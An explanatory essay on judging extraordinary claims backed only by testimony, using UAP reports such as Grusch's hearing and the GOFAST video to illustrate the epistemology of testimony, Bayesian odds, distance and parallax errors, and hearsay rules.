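# Judging extraordinary claims that rest on testimony without physical evidence

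## What is at issue when testimony is all there is

In July 2023 David Grusch, a former United States Air Force intelligence officer, told a congressional subcommittee under oath that the government had been secretly recovering "non-human origin technical vehicles" for decades, as NY1 (2023) reported. The Pentagon denied it, according to DW's *US Congress holds UFO hearing* (2023). Since May 2026 the Pentagon has been publishing its files on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official term for UFOs), and the eighth batch, released on 20 November, includes a 1952 CIA report on flying saucers and a video of something near a navy ship, according to Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026). No vehicle or part of one has been made public.

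That leaves everyone outside the government with the word of Grusch, people who agree with him, and people who don't. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge, have long asked how much to believe in that position. Judges, psychologists who study witnesses, and intelligence analysts face the same question in their work.

### The terms

Suppose a neighbour who keeps hens tells you that a goose got into the run last night and ate the corn. This is testimony, a person's statement that something is so, offered as a reason to believe it. Part of it is an observation report, an account of what she herself saw, heard or read, in this case a rustling at two in the morning and a large grey bird by the feed tray. Her claims that the bird was a goose and that it ate the corn are inferences, conclusions she drew from what she observed, quite possibly without noticing. A feather on the wire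 or footage from a camera over the gate would be physical evidence, meaning an object, sample or instrument record that other people can examine for themselves.

The same witness might instead say that the grey shape she saw at that hour was a dodo, not a goose. Dodos died out in the seventeenth century, so her claim is very improbable given what is already well established, before her testimony is taken into account. A claim like that is called extraordinary.

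Documents are hard to classify because they are physical objects but often amount to written testimony. The Pentagon's November 2026 files include a contractor's report with plans for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue", according to CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026). Anyone can now examine the report, but not the material. The contractor was still seeking that material, so the plans are not even testimony that the contractor ever had any.

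### Why nobody can do without testimony

Hardly anyone could live by a rule of giving no weight to claims backed only by someone's word. You know your date of birth because someone told you. Most of what people know about history, science, politics and one another reaches them the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whom sceptics like to quote against witnesses, thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites that line and adds that most philosophers on both sides of the modern debate agree with it. They disagree about how and when people learn from what others tell them.

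Physical evidence also depends on testimony. If a laboratory reports that a scrap of metal has a strange composition, the public still has to trust what people say about where the scrap came from, who handled it and what the instrument read. But another laboratory can ask to test the scrap itself.

### Earned trust and default trust

The Stanford entry opens its discussion with two cases. In the first, a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you are plainly entitled to believe her. In the second, a stranger you know nothing for or against tells you the same thing, and the question is whether you are entitled to believe it.

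Philosophers who think trust must be earned are called reductionists, because they reduce the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. On their view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable that do not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no "undefeated defeater", a standing reason to think that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists usually trace the view to Hume, although O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, presents this as an interpretation of Hume, and Hume's modern readers have argued about it.

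One version of reductionism asks for evidence that people in general tell the truth. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody can collect such evidence without relying on testimony. If I check what Alice told me by asking Bill, I then have to check Bill by asking Carly, and Carly by going back to Alice or asking a fourth person, and so on without end. Nor does anyone have time to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about medicine or history. *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a Metanexus review of Coady's book, describes how he used the amount that people take on trust as an argument against the reductive project as a whole.

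Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known reductionist of recent decades, agrees that "testimony in general" is the wrong thing to test. Friends, for example, are probably much more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Her local version of reductionism instead requires the hearer to have reasons to trust this speaker, on this topic, on this occasion. This is much easier to satisfy, but three-year-olds have no such reasons and surely learn things from their parents (Fricker makes an exception for small children). Some psychological evidence, which other researchers dispute, also suggests that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false. If they are, few hearers have the reasons that Fricker asks for.

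On the opposing view, a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say, and loses it only on finding a reason for doubt, called a defeater. The view goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, and Coady is among its modern defenders. Reid compared testimony with eyesight, which people trust without first proving it reliable. He thought nature (or God) had equipped people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when not to believe it. The standard objection is that this view makes hearers gullible. Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. You may know nothing against the blogger, but belief still seems foolish. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, written in what looks like English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no defeater, since nobody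 knows how truthful aliens are, but simply believing the notebook would be irrational.

In practice, the two camps disagree about unremarkable claims from unknown speakers. If a passer-by in a foreign city tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road, a follower of Reid believes it straight away, but a local reductionist has to find a reason first. Some reductionists think the setting supplies one, because people rarely give tourists false directions. Both camps would then follow the directions, so the dispute is often less dramatic than it sounds.

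The presumption in a speaker's favour holds only while the hearer has no good reason to think the statement false. If the passer-by adds that the hotel floats a metre above the pavement, everything the hearer knows about buildings is such a reason. Reid's follower then needs what Fricker required from the start: positive grounds for thinking that this speaker is right about this matter. The two positions are therefore closer on extraordinary claims, and neither lets us infer Grusch's conclusion from his oath alone.

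Some disagreement remains between reductionists and followers of Coady. A strict reductionist won't accept grounds that turn out to be more testimony, and most of what the public knows about Grusch's career, access and informants is testimony. A follower of Coady can give some weight to a colleague's endorsement. But the reductionist has a harder time explaining why the dodo claim is extraordinary, since very few people have checked for themselves that dodos are extinct.

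### A maxim without a definition

The popular formula "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is much older than the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom most people credit with it. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021), a chronology by a specialist in tracing quotations, starts in 1708 with Benjamin Bayly, a Bristol clergyman, who wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Bayly was writing about contemporaries who claimed direct revelations from God.

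Churchmen long used the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence against one another. Daniel Loxton's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Skepticblog, 2012) quotes an 1824 attack on the Quakers that relies on it. Loxton also found the modern wording, almost word for word, in a 1911 book defending spirit photography, whose author promised to provide the extraordinary evidence as far as space allowed.

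The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a reason for the maxim in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, written in the 1810s (Laplace, 1902, in English translation). He argued that witnesses can deceive or be deceived, and that the less probable the event they report, the more probable it is that one of these has happened instead.

Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist who helped to found the same sceptics' organisation as Sagan, wrote in 1975 that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". He imagined one witness who saw two men shaking hands last Saturday and another who saw two men floating in the air. The first might be lying and the second telling the truth, Truzzi allowed. Science still asks more of the second, because floating men would force a rebuilding of our view of nature. Sagan's wording, with "evidence" for "proof", dates from 1977 in O'Toole's list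 and reached a large public in his book *Broca's Brain* in 1979. (Loxton has Sagan using it by 1974, but gives *Broca's Brain* as the source, so the date looks like a slip.)

What neither man did was pin down "extraordinary". The geologist David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan gave no definition at all, and that Truzzi's, "unexpected", describes a feeling which varies with the observer. People can then use the maxim against anything out of favour. Deming's example is the proposal that a comet or asteroid impact set off a sudden cooling of the climate about 12,900 years ago. Its supporters had iridium and glass spherules to show for it, and critics still set it aside as an extraordinary claim. (The proposal remains heavily disputed, so this may not be the best case for Deming's point.)

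Deming takes his remedy from Hume's essay on miracles. On this view, a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations of exactly the same kind contradict it. Falling stones don't make an aeroplane's flight extraordinary, because a stone has no engine. Extraordinary evidence is a larger number of observations supporting the claim. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that lead floats. This definition is precise, but I think its drawbacks outweigh its precision.

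If past observations stop counting against a claim whenever the circumstances change, hardly any new claim is extraordinary. Even the claim that a locked hangar holds a crashed spacecraft would not be, since nobody has looked inside that hangar a million times and found it empty.

The physician David Weinberg offers a more usable reading in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, where he takes "extraordinary" to mean highly implausible. On this reading, a claim doesn't need better evidence just because it is new, useful or complicated. A critic of the maxim, writing for the philosophy site IAI, argues that every breath you take contains about one molecule from Julius Caesar's last breath, which sounds incredible but can be established with a chemistry textbook and some arithmetic. This hardly refutes Weinberg's reading, because the textbook already makes the claim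 probable, even though it is surprising.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns "implausible" and "good evidence" into quantities. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that a 2 per cent probability means odds of 2 to 98, or 1:49. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

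In symbols, with $C$ for the claim and $T$ for the testimony:

$$\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(\text{not }C\mid T)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(T\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the testimony, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The second probability is the false-report rate.

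The rule follows from a principle in Laplace's essay. The probability of a cause, given an event, is a fraction. The numerator is the probability that the cause would produce the event, times the probability of the cause itself. The denominator is the sum of the same products for every possible cause. When the fraction for "the claim is true" is divided by the fraction for "the claim is false", the denominators cancel.

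In Weinberg's example, a colleague called Homer is often late for work. There are only two possible causes, heavy traffic (98 per cent of the time) and alien abduction (2 per cent), and Homer names the true cause 95 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 late arrivals, traffic causes 980, and Homer wrongly blames aliens for 49 of them. Aliens cause the other 20, and he reports 19 of those correctly. So he blames aliens 68 times and is right 19 times, or 28 per cent. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19, and multiplying the prior odds of 1:49 by 19 gives 19:49.

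| Homer's excuse | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 49:1 | 19 | 931:1 | 99.9% |
| Aliens, if they cause 2% of delays | 1:49 | 19 | 19:49 | 28% |
| Aliens, if they cause one delay in a million | 1:999,999 | 19 | 19:999,999 | 0.002% |

Homer is equally honest in every row. Weinberg admits that real cases are never this neat, since there are more than two explanations, nobody knows the frequencies, and a witness may be more accurate about one kind of event than another. Still, the rule defines the terms that Sagan's maxim left undefined: an extraordinary claim has tiny prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio large enough to make up for them. If the prior odds are one in a million, the ratio has to reach about a million before the claim is as likely as not. A single observation can provide that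 ratio, though Deming's counting would suggest that a million are needed. One live dodo in the neighbour's kitchen would be enough, because hardly anything except the survival of dodos could explain it.

A low prior probability does not by itself make a report unlikely to be true, as Laplace also saw. In his example, a witness who deceives one time in ten reports that the ball drawn from an urn of a thousand numbered balls is number 79. The prior probability of 79 is one in a thousand, but the report is 90 per cent likely to be true, because a deceiver with no favourite number would rarely pick 79 from the 999 wrong ones. Laplace then gives the witness a stake in number 79, large enough that a deceiver would pick it one time in nine. The probability that the report is true falls to 9 in 120, or 7.5 per cent.

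Dodos and crashed spacecraft are much more like the number with the stake on it. Everybody already knows these stories, so a person who misreads a grey shape in the dark, or who wants to be interesting, is far more likely to report one of them than to name any particular ball in an urn.

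## Separate what was observed from what was concluded

The neighbour who reports a dodo may be right about the grey shape, the hour and the feed tray. If she is wrong, the mistake happened somewhere between seeing the shape and naming the bird. It is hard to judge how likely that mistake was without knowing where it happened, so the first step with an extraordinary report is to separate what the witness observed from what she concluded.

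### Six layers in a statement

Jon Kosloski, then the new director of AARO, the Pentagon office that investigates UAP reports, told senators about a sighting by a law enforcement officer in the western United States (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Activities of the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office*, 2024). The officer saw a large orange orb a couple of miles off, drove towards it, and came upon a "blacker than black" object 40 to 60 metres from his car. It was 4 to 6 feet wide, about the size of a Prius. It tilted, shot upwards 10 to 100 times faster than any drone he had ever seen, and gave off red and blue light that lit up the inside of the car.

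His report, and what people might go on to say about it, has six layers:

| Layer | In the officer's case | Could he have observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | A very dark shape in a lit area, which rose out of view; coloured light in the car | Yes |
| Description | "Blacker than black", "tilted", "shot up" | Mostly, though the words already interpret a little |
| Estimated quantities | 40 to 60 metres away, 4 to 6 feet wide, 10 to 100 times faster than a drone | Only in part, since all three depend on judging distance |
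| Identification | One solid thing, the same thing as the orange orb, a vehicle | Only if he already knew such things by sight |
| Cause | An engine, a trick of the light | No |
| Maker | A private firm, a foreign state, someone who isn't human | No |

The officer, as Kosloski relayed him, offered no cause or maker. Kosloski was a little less careful. He called the case anomalous because of "the size of the vehicle" and its great acceleration, although the only vehicle anyone had clearly seen was the officer's own car. The size and the acceleration also both rest on the 40 to 60 metres. (The officer had lit ground around the object to judge by, so his estimate may be a decent one.)

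One way to sort a statement into these layers is to check whether the witness would have had the same experience if a given part of it were false. If so, that part is an inference. Kosloski also described two carloads of contractors who watched a metallic cylinder the size of an airliner hang still for 15 to 20 seconds and then disappear. They would have had much the same experience if a change in the light had made them lose sight of it. They observed that they could no longer see the cylinder, and inferred that it had disappeared.

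Camera footage has the same problem. In a 2013 infrared video from Puerto Rico, an object seems to fly into the sea and out again. AARO concluded that the object had only passed in front of water at the same temperature, so it did not stand out in the infrared image. It also concluded that the object was probably a pair of balloons or sky lanterns drifting over the airport at about 7 knots.

Grusch's phrase "non-human origin technical vehicles" contains only conclusions about the objects' identity, cause and maker. Anyone weighing the claim has to ask separately what Grusch himself saw, read or heard.

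### Why distance is the weak link

Eyes register directions. When somebody looks at a thing in the sky, they see how wide an angle it covers (its angular size) and how fast that angle sweeps along (its angular speed). True size and true speed follow only once a distance $R$ comes in:

$$\text{size}\approx R\,\Phi \qquad\qquad \text{speed across the line of sight}=R\,\omega$$

Here $\Phi$ is the angular size in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees) and $\omega$ is the angular speed in radians per second.

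An object that looks half a degree wide, like the full moon, and crosses ten degrees of sky every second could be a 30-centimetre balloon 34 metres away, drifting on a breeze at 6 metres a second. It could also be a 30-metre disc 3.4 kilometres away, moving at 600 metres a second, well above the speed of sound. A single observer looking at a featureless shape would see the same thing in both cases.

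People can usually judge distance on the ground because they know how big cars and cows are, they see that a barn hides part of a tree, and their two eyes give slightly different views of nearby things. When an unfamiliar object appears against an empty sky, there are almost none of these cues. The witness assumes a distance, usually without noticing, and infers the size and speed from it. A pilot who says that something was a mile off, as big as a bus and doing 1,000 knots seems to be reporting three separate observations, but the size and speed both depend on the guessed distance.

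In NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023), a panel of scientists singled out distance as the key to checking any claim of anomalous speed or acceleration. The panel added that inherently credible witnesses can still misjudge distance and speed. (How often they do so is a matter for the section on error rates.)

A camera doesn't remove the problem unless it also records the distance to the object. In *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026) examined all 112 videos from military aircraft in the Pentagon's first five batches of UAP files. To calculate an object's speed from its movement on the screen, they needed its distance, the aircraft's own velocity, the angle of the object's path, and the angular scale of the picture. No video supplied all four, largely because of redactions. Kopparapu told Hanks (2026), in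 *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that distance was perhaps the most important missing measurement.

One clip, from 1996, has a scale printed across the picture. A small dark body about 0.012 radians wide crosses it at about 2.1 radians a second. If the body was 50 metres from the camera, it was about 60 centimetres wide and passed at 105 metres a second relative to the aircraft, as a bird would if the aircraft overtook it at about 235 mph. If it was one kilometre away, it was 12 metres wide and moving at several times the speed of sound.

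### The GOFAST video, worked through

In January 2015, an F/A-18F crew filmed the Navy's GOFAST video in infrared off the coast of Florida. For 34 seconds, a small bright dot appears to race along just above the sea. The display shows the range to the dot.

NASA's panel listed the readings needed to check that impression: the camera's downward and sideways angles, the range, the aircraft's altitude and speed, and the time. AARO's *"Go Fast" Case Resolution* (2025) gives these readings at two moments 13 seconds apart.

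| Reading on the display | Start | 13 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle below the horizontal | 29° | 35° |
| Camera angle to the left of the nose | 49° | 57° |
| Range to the object | 4.0 nautical miles (7,408 m) | 3.4 nautical miles (6,297 m) |
| Aircraft altitude | 25,000 ft (7,620 m) | 25,010 ft (7,623 m) |
| Aircraft speed | Mach 0.61 (188 m/s) | Mach 0.62 (191 m/s) |

The line from the camera to the object is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so the object was 7,408 × sin 29° = 3,591 metres below the jet and 4,029 metres (about 13,200 feet) above the sea. The later readings give almost the same height. NASA's panel also calculated a height of 13,000 feet, with 4.2 miles between the object and the patch of ocean behind it.

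At the start, the object's horizontal distance from the jet was 7,408 × cos 29° = 6,479 metres. At a sideways angle of 49°, that puts the object 4,251 metres ahead of the jet and 4,890 metres to its left.

**The jet's own movement.** The jet was flying at about 190 metres a second and banking at 14°, which makes an aircraft fly in a circle of radius

$$\frac{v^2}{g\tan 14^\circ}=\frac{190^2}{9.81\times 0.249}\approx 14{,}760\ \text{m}$$

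In 13 seconds it covered 2,470 metres of that circle and turned 9.6° to the left. It ended 2,461 metres ahead of its starting point and 207 metres to the left.

At the end, the object was 6,297 × cos 35° = 5,158 metres away horizontally. Its direction was 57° + 9.6° = 66.6° to the left of the jet's original heading, so it was 2,049 metres ahead of the jet's new position and 4,734 metres to the left. Adding the jet's movement puts the object 4,510 metres ahead of the starting point and 4,941 metres to the left.

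**Speed.** Between the two readings the object had therefore moved 259 metres forward, 51 metres to the left and 21 metres in height:

$$\sqrt{259^2+51^2+21^2}\approx 265\ \text{m in 13 s}\approx 20\ \text{m/s}\approx 45\ \text{mph}$$

NASA's panel used a 22-second stretch and got 390 metres, or 40 mph.

To see where the impression of speed comes from, suppose that the dot really is at the surface, and extend both lines of sight down to the water. They meet the sea about 2.2 kilometres apart, so a dot skimming the waves would be doing roughly 170 metres a second, or 380 mph. Nearly all of that comes from the jet. A line from a moving aircraft through a fixed object pivots around the object, and its far end swings backwards over the sea. This effect is called parallax. For a motionless object at height $h$, seen from an aircraft flying towards it at height $H$ and speed $V$, the far end moves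 at

$$v_{\text{sea}}=V\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

With GOFAST's heights and speed, this comes to about 210 metres a second. The calculation is the same even though the jet was flying past the object. The result differs from 170 because the object was drifting slowly in the jet's direction.

The height estimate is much more reliable than the speed estimate. The display rounds the range to a tenth of a nautical mile, so either range used to calculate the speed could be off by 93 metres, a third of the distance the object supposedly moved. AARO reduced this error by noting the exact frames in which the digits changed, and got 39 mph. Rounding matters much less for the height, because an object at wave level would have been about 8.5 nautical miles away at the start, more than twice the range displayed.

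Wind affects the estimate more than rounding does. The Mach reading gives the jet's speed relative to the surrounding air, and NASA's panel noted that its own calculation had neglected wind. Past weather data showed AARO that winds were 52 metres a second at the jet's altitude and 31 at the object's. Nobody knows which way the jet was heading, so AARO tried every wind direction. If the jet was flying into the wind, the object was moving almost exactly like a balloon, within 5° of the wind's direction and 2 metres a second faster. If the jet had a tailwind, the object was moving at 161 mph over the sea, 92 mph faster than the air around it.

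AARO's estimates of the object's speed range from 72 to 161 mph, so the widely quoted 40 mph is probably too low. All of these speeds are ordinary for something in the air, and in February 2025 AARO declared with "high confidence" that the object had not moved at anomalous speeds. AARO couldn't identify the object, but another agency's pixel analysis suggested it was a metre across or less, comparable to a small drone or a bird.

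Both analyses have critics, including some sceptics. On the debunking forum Metabunk, contributors to Mendel's thread *NASA panel analyzes GO FAST* put the possible speeds at 40 to 115 mph, depending on wind, and pointed out that the panel had no more evidence than they did that the displayed range was reliable. Others, in *"GO FAST" Footage from Tom DeLonge's To The Stars Academy*, objected that AARO gave no error bars and that its lowest speed relative to the wind should have been zero, since drifting with the wind was well within the uncertainty. They also asked how the jet had measured the range, but AARO says only that the tracker's lock on the target made a range available.

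Ryan Graves, a former Navy pilot, complained to Sharp (2024), in *Broken AARO*, that AARO had never spoken to the officer who recorded the video. He said the crew hadn't been interested in the object's speed and had described it as one of four flying side by side, about a mile apart. Their account doesn't affect the speed calculation, but it is relevant to identifying the object, and asking the officer would have been easy. Joshua Semeter, the physicist who did the calculation for NASA, told Kuhn (2025), in *3 ways scientists use math to help debunk UFO videos*, that a drone doing 40 mph over the ocean might matter a lot to national security, although the speed is also consistent with the wind.

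### How courts and intelligence agencies draw the line

American courts have to separate observation from inference every day. Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own word can be that evidence, so the bar is low. Someone who heard a colleague describe a crashed craft has personal knowledge of the conversation and none of the craft. (Separate rules on hearsay govern whether the conversation can help to prove that the craft exists.)

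Rule 701 allows ordinary witnesses to give opinions that are rationally based on their own perception, help the jury, and don't rest on specialised knowledge. The advisory committee's note on the rule quotes an appeals court's list of suitable topics, which includes identity, size, weight and distance, because people can hardly describe such things without some inference. So the officer with the black object could tell a jury that it was 50 metres away and as big as a car. His estimate could still be wrong, and the other side's lawyer could ask how he judged the distance.

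Rule 702 governs expert opinion. Since December 2023, its text has required the side that calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The GOFAST calculation is expert opinion, and a pilot's statement that no known aircraft could have done what he saw usually is too, because it draws on his knowledge of aircraft. A fighter pilot's training might well qualify him as an expert, but if he didn't know how far away the object was, he would struggle to show that he had sufficient data.

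Intelligence agencies have a similar rule for written reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, analysts should state it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption is wrong.

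A separate heading for assumptions is useful for sightings because the object's distance is usually assumed. In the GOFAST video, the information is a dot crossing a picture of the sea, and the judgment is that something was moving very fast. That judgment depends on the assumption that the dot was near the water. Anyone who had written that assumption down would probably have checked it against the range on the display.

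### Is any observation free of interpretation?

Philosophers of science have long objected that there are no bare observations to separate out. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun went round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth went round the sun, watching the same dawn. In Hanson's example, Tycho sees the sun climb while Kepler sees the horizon drop away. Expectations can shape what witnesses see, not just how they describe it, and witnesses cannot go back and look again without those expectations. Instrument readings have a similar problem, since "4.0 nautical miles" is the product of a tracker and its software.

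The objection is correct, and it shows that observation and inference differ in degree. Some statements depend on many more things being right than others do. "A dark shape rose out of view" depends on the officer's eyes and memory. "A craft accelerated upwards at enormous speed" also depends on his estimate of the distance and on the shape being a craft. If either of those was wrong, the first statement could still be true.

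People who disagree about a conclusion can often separate it from the observation by looking for what they both accept. Tycho and Kepler would agree that the gap between the bright disc and the horizon was growing. Graves and AARO agree that a small object crossed the screen while the display showed certain numbers.

Removing every inference from a statement can waste good evidence, though. An experienced birdwatcher who says "heron" is probably more reliable about the bird than about the exact shade of its neck, because people often recognise familiar things more accurately than they can describe them. This is a reason to trust the neighbour about geese, but it doesn't support identifications of things a witness has never seen before.

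### A sighting report in two columns

In September 2026 the Pentagon released a mission report from an Air Force crew working over the Middle East on the night of 29 July 2025, along with a minute of infrared video. The report describes six small spherical objects, flying as a group, that "seemed to be agile, frequently changing direction" and could do so "quickly and simultaneously". It estimates that they were flying southeast at 480 mph and 22,000 feet, but does not mention any measurement of range.

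Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026), in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, think the crew were flying a drone remotely, which would mean they saw everything on a screen. The researchers used an island in the opening seconds for scale and found that the group crosses the surface of the sea at about 665 mph. By the parallax formula, a motionless object at 78 per cent of the aircraft's height would appear to move at that speed if the aircraft was flying at roughly 185 mph.

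The researchers also found that each point brightens and dims at its own rate, between seven and eight times a second, within the range of birds' wingbeats. They conclude that the six objects were a small flock of birds, each appearing at most about 30 centimetres across. They concede that the birds would have had to fly at about 4.6 kilometres, which few birds do, and that they cannot use the video to rule out fast objects much farther away.

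The left-hand column of the table below comes mostly from the video, because the report consists largely of conclusions. "Birds" would also go in the right-hand column.

| Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|
| Six bright points appeared close together on an infrared screen. | Six small objects were flying as a group. |
| Each point looked round, and was about as wide as the sensor's own blur. | The objects were spherical. |
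| Within a second or two the points went from a line to a clump, to pairs, to a loose ring. | The objects were agile and kept changing direction. |
| At times all six points shifted across the screen together, while the camera was turning to follow them. | The objects could change direction simultaneously. |
| The points slid down the screen past an island, in line with the aircraft's own track. | The objects were flying southeast at 480 mph. |
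| The sea was behind the points as they passed the island. | The objects were at 22,000 feet, which is higher than the researchers' estimate for the aircraft looking down on them. |

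## Trace how the witness knows and count independent sources

The neighbour who reported a dodo saw a grey shape for herself. If she had instead heard the story from her lodger, who had heard it from a man at the pub, she would have observed only a conversation, and anyone who wanted to know about the bird would have to find the man at the pub. Much of Grusch's evidence is secondhand in this way, since he told Congress that he was relying largely on what other people had told him.

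### What to ask

A good start is to ask whether the witness saw the thing, read about it or heard about it. People leave this out without meaning to mislead, because someone who has only heard about a dodo in a shed might naturally say "there's a dodo in that shed." One account can also combine all three. Someone may have read a budget line, heard a colleague explain what the money was for, and seen only a locked door.

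A witness who only read about an event knows what a document says, so it matters who wrote the document and whether that author was there. A document on official letterhead can still contain a rumour.

A witness who heard about an event from someone else should be able to say from whom. If the informant's name is secret, the informant's job and the date of the conversation still give an investigator something to check. "People in a position to know" gives an investigator nothing to check, and two witnesses who use that phrase may be relying on the same person.

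An informant may not have been in a position to know what they claim. A lodger who reports on the hen run, for example, may have a window that faces the road instead. A security clearance is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because it makes someone eligible to learn secrets but doesn't show that anyone told them this one.

The last thing to check is whether anyone has spoken to the informant. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence relied on a man code-named Curveball, who said he had worked as a chemical engineer in support of an Iraqi biological weapons programme. He had made it up. Curveball was talking to German intelligence, and CIA officers did not question him until 2004, so officials in Washington could confirm that they had received his reports but could hardly vouch for him.

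### Why courts restrict hearsay

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement that a person did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless a federal statute, another rule of evidence or another Supreme Court rule allows it. The legal definition is broader than the everyday one, so a letter or a witness's own earlier remark can be hearsay.

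Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it. The advisory committee's notes in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) mention a case in which customers' letters of complaint weren't hearsay when offered as the reason for cancelling a dealer's franchise, because all that mattered was that the customers had complained. Similarly, a colleague's remark to Grusch about a crashed craft would be hearsay as evidence of the craft, but not as evidence of why Grusch went to Congress.

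The committee traces the trouble with hearsay to three things any testimony depends on: perception, memory and narration. (Some writers add sincerity, which the committee treats as part of the other three.) Courts try to encourage accuracy in all three by requiring witnesses to swear an oath, appear in person and face cross-examination. An absent informant has usually done none of this. Each further person in the chain adds more chances for a mistake, because they also have to hear, remember and describe the account correctly.

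Of the three conditions, the committee gives most weight to cross-examination. It quotes the jurist John Henry Wigmore, who called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and adds that not everyone may agree. A recent change to Rule 801 also relies on cross-examination. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered that from 1 December 2026 a witness's earlier statement that is inconsistent with the testimony no longer counts as hearsay, provided that the witness can be cross-examined about it. The previous rule also required the earlier statement to have been made under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the change lets lawyers use such statements as evidence of what happened as well as to attack the witness's credibility.

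The committee did not want to exclude all hearsay, and wrote that a blanket ban would be "clear folly" when the choice is between second-best evidence and none. American law therefore has many exceptions, including one for dying declarations, and under Rule 805 every link in a chain of hearsay needs its own exception. The committee rejected letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay on its merits, because that would give them too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. Someone who is only deciding what to believe has neither problem and can give hearsay less weight.

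### What each retelling costs

How much weaker a second-hand report is than a first-hand one depends mostly on how often the people in between would produce the story without having heard it. Suppose the original witness makes a claim 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 90. A second person, the relay, passes on a real report 90 per cent of the time. When there was no report, the relay still produces the claim 5 per cent of the time, by misunderstanding a conversation, misremembering it or making the claim up.

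If the claim is true, there are two ways for us to hear it from the relay. The witness reports it and the relay passes it on (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or the witness says nothing and the relay produces it anyway (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). If the claim is false, the same two routes have probabilities of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. So the ratio is

$$\frac{0.81+0.005}{0.009+0.0495}=\frac{0.815}{0.0585}\approx 14$$

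The calculation for a second relay is the same, with 81.5 and 5.85 per cent in place of 90 and 1.

| Relays between us and the witness | We hear the claim, if it is true | We hear the claim, if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| One | 81.5% | 5.9% | 14 |
| Two | 74.3% | 10.0% | 7.4 |
| Three | 68.1% | 13.5% | 5.1 |
| Ten | 44.5% | 27.0% | 1.6 |

After one retelling, false claims that start with the relay make up 0.0495 of the 0.0585, or about 85 per cent of the false reports that reach us. Improving the original witness therefore hardly helps. Even a witness who always reported the truth would raise the ratio only to 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The chain is weaker than its weakest link, because the relay alone has a ratio of 18 and the chain has 14.

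If the relay takes notes and, when the witness hasn't made the claim, attributes it to them only 1 per cent of the time, the ratio rises from 14 to 43. Talking to the witness directly brings it back to 90.

All these figures are assumptions. Five per cent may be much too high for a careful investigator and too low for a story that everyone in the office already knows. The arithmetic also assumes that each relay is equally likely to go wrong whether or not the claim is true, which is reasonable if the person relaying it knows only what the witness said about the matter.

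### Five witnesses who agree

Several first-hand witnesses can greatly strengthen a claim if their errors are independent. Suppose five witnesses would each report an event 90 per cent of the time if it happened and 9 per cent of the time if it did not. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the ratios multiply, so the five together have a ratio of 100,000. That would raise the odds of a claim from one in a million to about one in ten.

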